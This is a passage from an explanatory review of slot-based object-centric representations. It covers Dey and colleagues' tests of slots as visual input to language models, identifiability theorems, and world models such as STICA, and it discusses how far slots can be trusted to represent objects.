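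Dey and colleagues fed each representation to pretrained language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They first used 558,000 image-text pairs to train a small network to translate the visual vectors into the language model's input format. Then they trained that network and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. The table gives scores for the language model Phi-4 with features from DINOv2. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, CV-Bench and GQA consist of questions about images, and RefCOCO tests whether the model can locate an object from a description.

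| Visual input | POPE | CV-Bench | GQA | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense features | 86.8 | 62.9 | 61.9 | 65.5 |
| DINOSAUR slots | 81.8 | 57.8 | 53.7 | 31.0 |
| FT-DINO slots | 82.5 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 43.9 |
| GLASS slots | 81.6 | 57.3 | 53.4 | 39.3 |

The gap was largest on RefCOCO, where even dense features from the older DINOv1 scored 46.2. Dense features won in all but a few of the settings in the paper's tables, although Dey and colleagues say they won in all of them. With the smallest language model, for example, GLASS slots scored 46.7 on CV-Bench, while dense DINOv2 features scored 44.3.

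Dey and colleagues also ran FT-DINO with 64 and 144 slots to test whether having only seven explained the gap. With the language model Vicuna, its POPE score was 82.3 with seven slots, 83.7 with 64 and 83.2 with 144, all below the 86.8 of dense features. They conclude that the problem lies in how the slots encode the image. A concurrent study by Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth has a different emphasis. By Dey and colleagues' account, it found slots competitive given how few visual vectors they use.

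A further control kept the slot masks but replaced each slot with the average of the dense features inside its mask. For FT-DINO with seven slots, this raised the accuracy of predicting an object's category from 49.1 to 61.2 per cent, and the CV-Bench score from 55.5 to 58.5. For DINOSAUR it made almost no difference, with category accuracy at 62.8 per cent either way. So FT-DINO's encoding step loses much more information than averaging does, while DINOSAUR's loses little more.

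The same control gives some evidence that good masks help. When both methods used averaged features, FT-DINO's better masks led to a CV-Bench score of 58.5, against 56.2 for DINOSAUR's, but FT-DINO's category accuracy was slightly lower, at 61.2 per cent against 62.8.

Dey and colleagues also tested whether dense features already group patches into objects. They trained a small classifier on labelled object masks to judge whether two patches belonged to the same object, and compared its accuracy with that of the slots in FT-DINO, which learned without such labels. The classifier was more accurate on small objects (79.2 per cent of pairs, against 69.8 for FT-DINO) but less accurate on large ones (71.1 per cent, against 75.4). Because the classifier learned from labels, the result shows that dense features contain the grouping information, but not that a model could extract it without labels.

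### Why a useful slot need not be a correct one

None of these scores measures identifiability, because the photographs come without true latent variables. A model can also have one of the two properties without the other. The rotated code for the two balls is useful to any network that uses both of its entries, although neither entry represents a single ball. And because the definition allows any smooth invertible recoding, a slot could satisfy it and still store a colour in a way too convoluted for a simple classifier to read.

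When the number of slots in FT-DINO increased from seven to 144, the accuracy of predicting an object's category rose from 49.1 to 68.9 per cent, even though the model moved further from having one slot per object. The images came from COCO, whose photographs contain fewer than ten objects on average, so most of the 144 slots must share an object, cover background or stay empty. Part of the gain may arise because the scoring can choose each object's best match from more slots.

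Dey and colleagues rebuilt the dense features from the slots and retrained the language model on the result. Its POPE score fell from 86.8 to 82.2 for DINOSAUR and 83.1 for FT-DINO. The slots had lost information that mattered for the task, so the theorems' assumption of perfect reconstruction was false for these models.

Planning success is no better a test of recovery. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, planning success on PushT rose closely with mask quality, with a correlation of 0.96 across training checkpoints, but levelled off once the masks were good. A model whose encoder visibly broke objects into pieces reached 74.7 per cent. Adding the robot's own position as an input and training the model to predict hidden slots raised this to 85.3 per cent. A model with clean slots and neither addition reached 84.7 per cent, so we can't tell from the success rate alone which model had the better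 slots.

GOLeWM has no decoder and learns by predicting its own future slots. The theorems about decoders therefore don't apply to it, and there is no decoder Jacobian to compute. It still succeeded in an average of 92.9 per cent of trials across four tasks, compared with 82.3 per cent for a variant trained to reconstruct images.

### A world model for reinforcement learning

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) introduces STICA, an agent that learns to act by trial and error. It encodes each camera image with Slot Attention, predicts how the slots will change, and practises on the predicted sequences. In the Safety Gym tests, the agent must reach targets or press buttons among obstacles in simulated 3D scenes. STICA's mean return over eight tasks was 12.4, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3, a strong agent without slots, although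 DreamerV3 did better on one of the simpler tasks.

STICA resembles the models in the theory in two ways, since it learns to reconstruct images and draws each slot separately. The premises themselves fare worse:

| Premise | Status in STICA |
|---|---|
| Generator | fails, because objects can hide one another in the first-person view |
| Decoder | fails, because a softmax blends the slots |
| Exact optimum | untested, and the loss includes two terms besides reconstruction |
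| Matching dimensions | fails, because the slots are discrete and the number of visible objects varies |
| Scene within range | untested for the predicted sequences on which the agent practises |

The slots' discreteness alone rules out exact recovery. Each slot consists of 16 variables with eight categories each, which allows 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, different codes. That is enough for a good approximation, but an invertible function can't map a continuous range of positions onto a finite set. The model also samples the categories at random, so the same image can produce different codes.

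Nishimoto and Matsubara interpret the slots of an agent that estimates how relevant each slot is to its task and adjusts its attention accordingly. They colour the region each slot draws by the attention the slot receives. In these pictures, the part of the network that estimates future reward attends almost only to the target. They describe the attention weights as human-interpretable causal influences, but explain that "causality" here means dependence between slots and outputs, not causal inference in the statistical sense.

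The interpretation assumes that the slot that draws the target contains information only about the target. If that slot also stored the position of a nearby obstacle, the agent could use it to steer around the obstacle while the picture showed attention only on the target. The main text reports returns, comparisons with parts of the agent removed, and pictures of slots and attention, but no measure of slot recovery. The returns can't replace such a measure, because in the comparisons a slot-based world model alone improved performance only marginally, and the adjusted attention contributed much more.

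The missing test would be fairly easy to run, because the simulator holds the true position of every object. One could move a single obstacle, encode the scene before and after, and see which slots change. Comparing the attention weights before and after the move would show whether the agent responds to the obstacle through the target's slot.

### How far the theorems justify reading slots

The case for relying on the theorems is that they let anyone judge a model by measurable quantities instead of by how its pictures look. Without them, there would be no reason to link low compositional contrast to correct slots. The experiment with MONet and Slot Attention supports this link in models that violate several of the premises. On this view, a slot model with accurate reconstructions and low compositional contrast on simple scenes deserves some trust, much as engineers trust the ideal gas law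 at ordinary pressures.

The comparison with gases fails because engineers know how large the error is for gases, while no theorem bounds how much the slots of a softmax-masked model can mix. The example with two tubes of liquid showed that slots can mix completely while reconstruction stays perfect. Slot recovery also hasn't been tested on ordinary photographs. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the models in use, and the evidence that their slots recover objects is a correlation on simple images.

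That correlation justifies using the theory to choose between models and look for faults. High contrast is a sign of mixed slots if the scenes are compositional and the reconstructions are accurate, by the converse of the 2023 theorem. Low contrast is weaker evidence that the slots are unmixed, because the decoder may ignore other information in a slot.

The evidence needed about a slot depends on how it will be used. Moving a cup in a decoded image only requires that one slot control the cup's pixels and no others. The decoder's Jacobian can show this for small changes to the slot. Someone who trains a robot's controller on that slot and expects it to ignore a plate also needs evidence that the slot stays the same when the plate moves.
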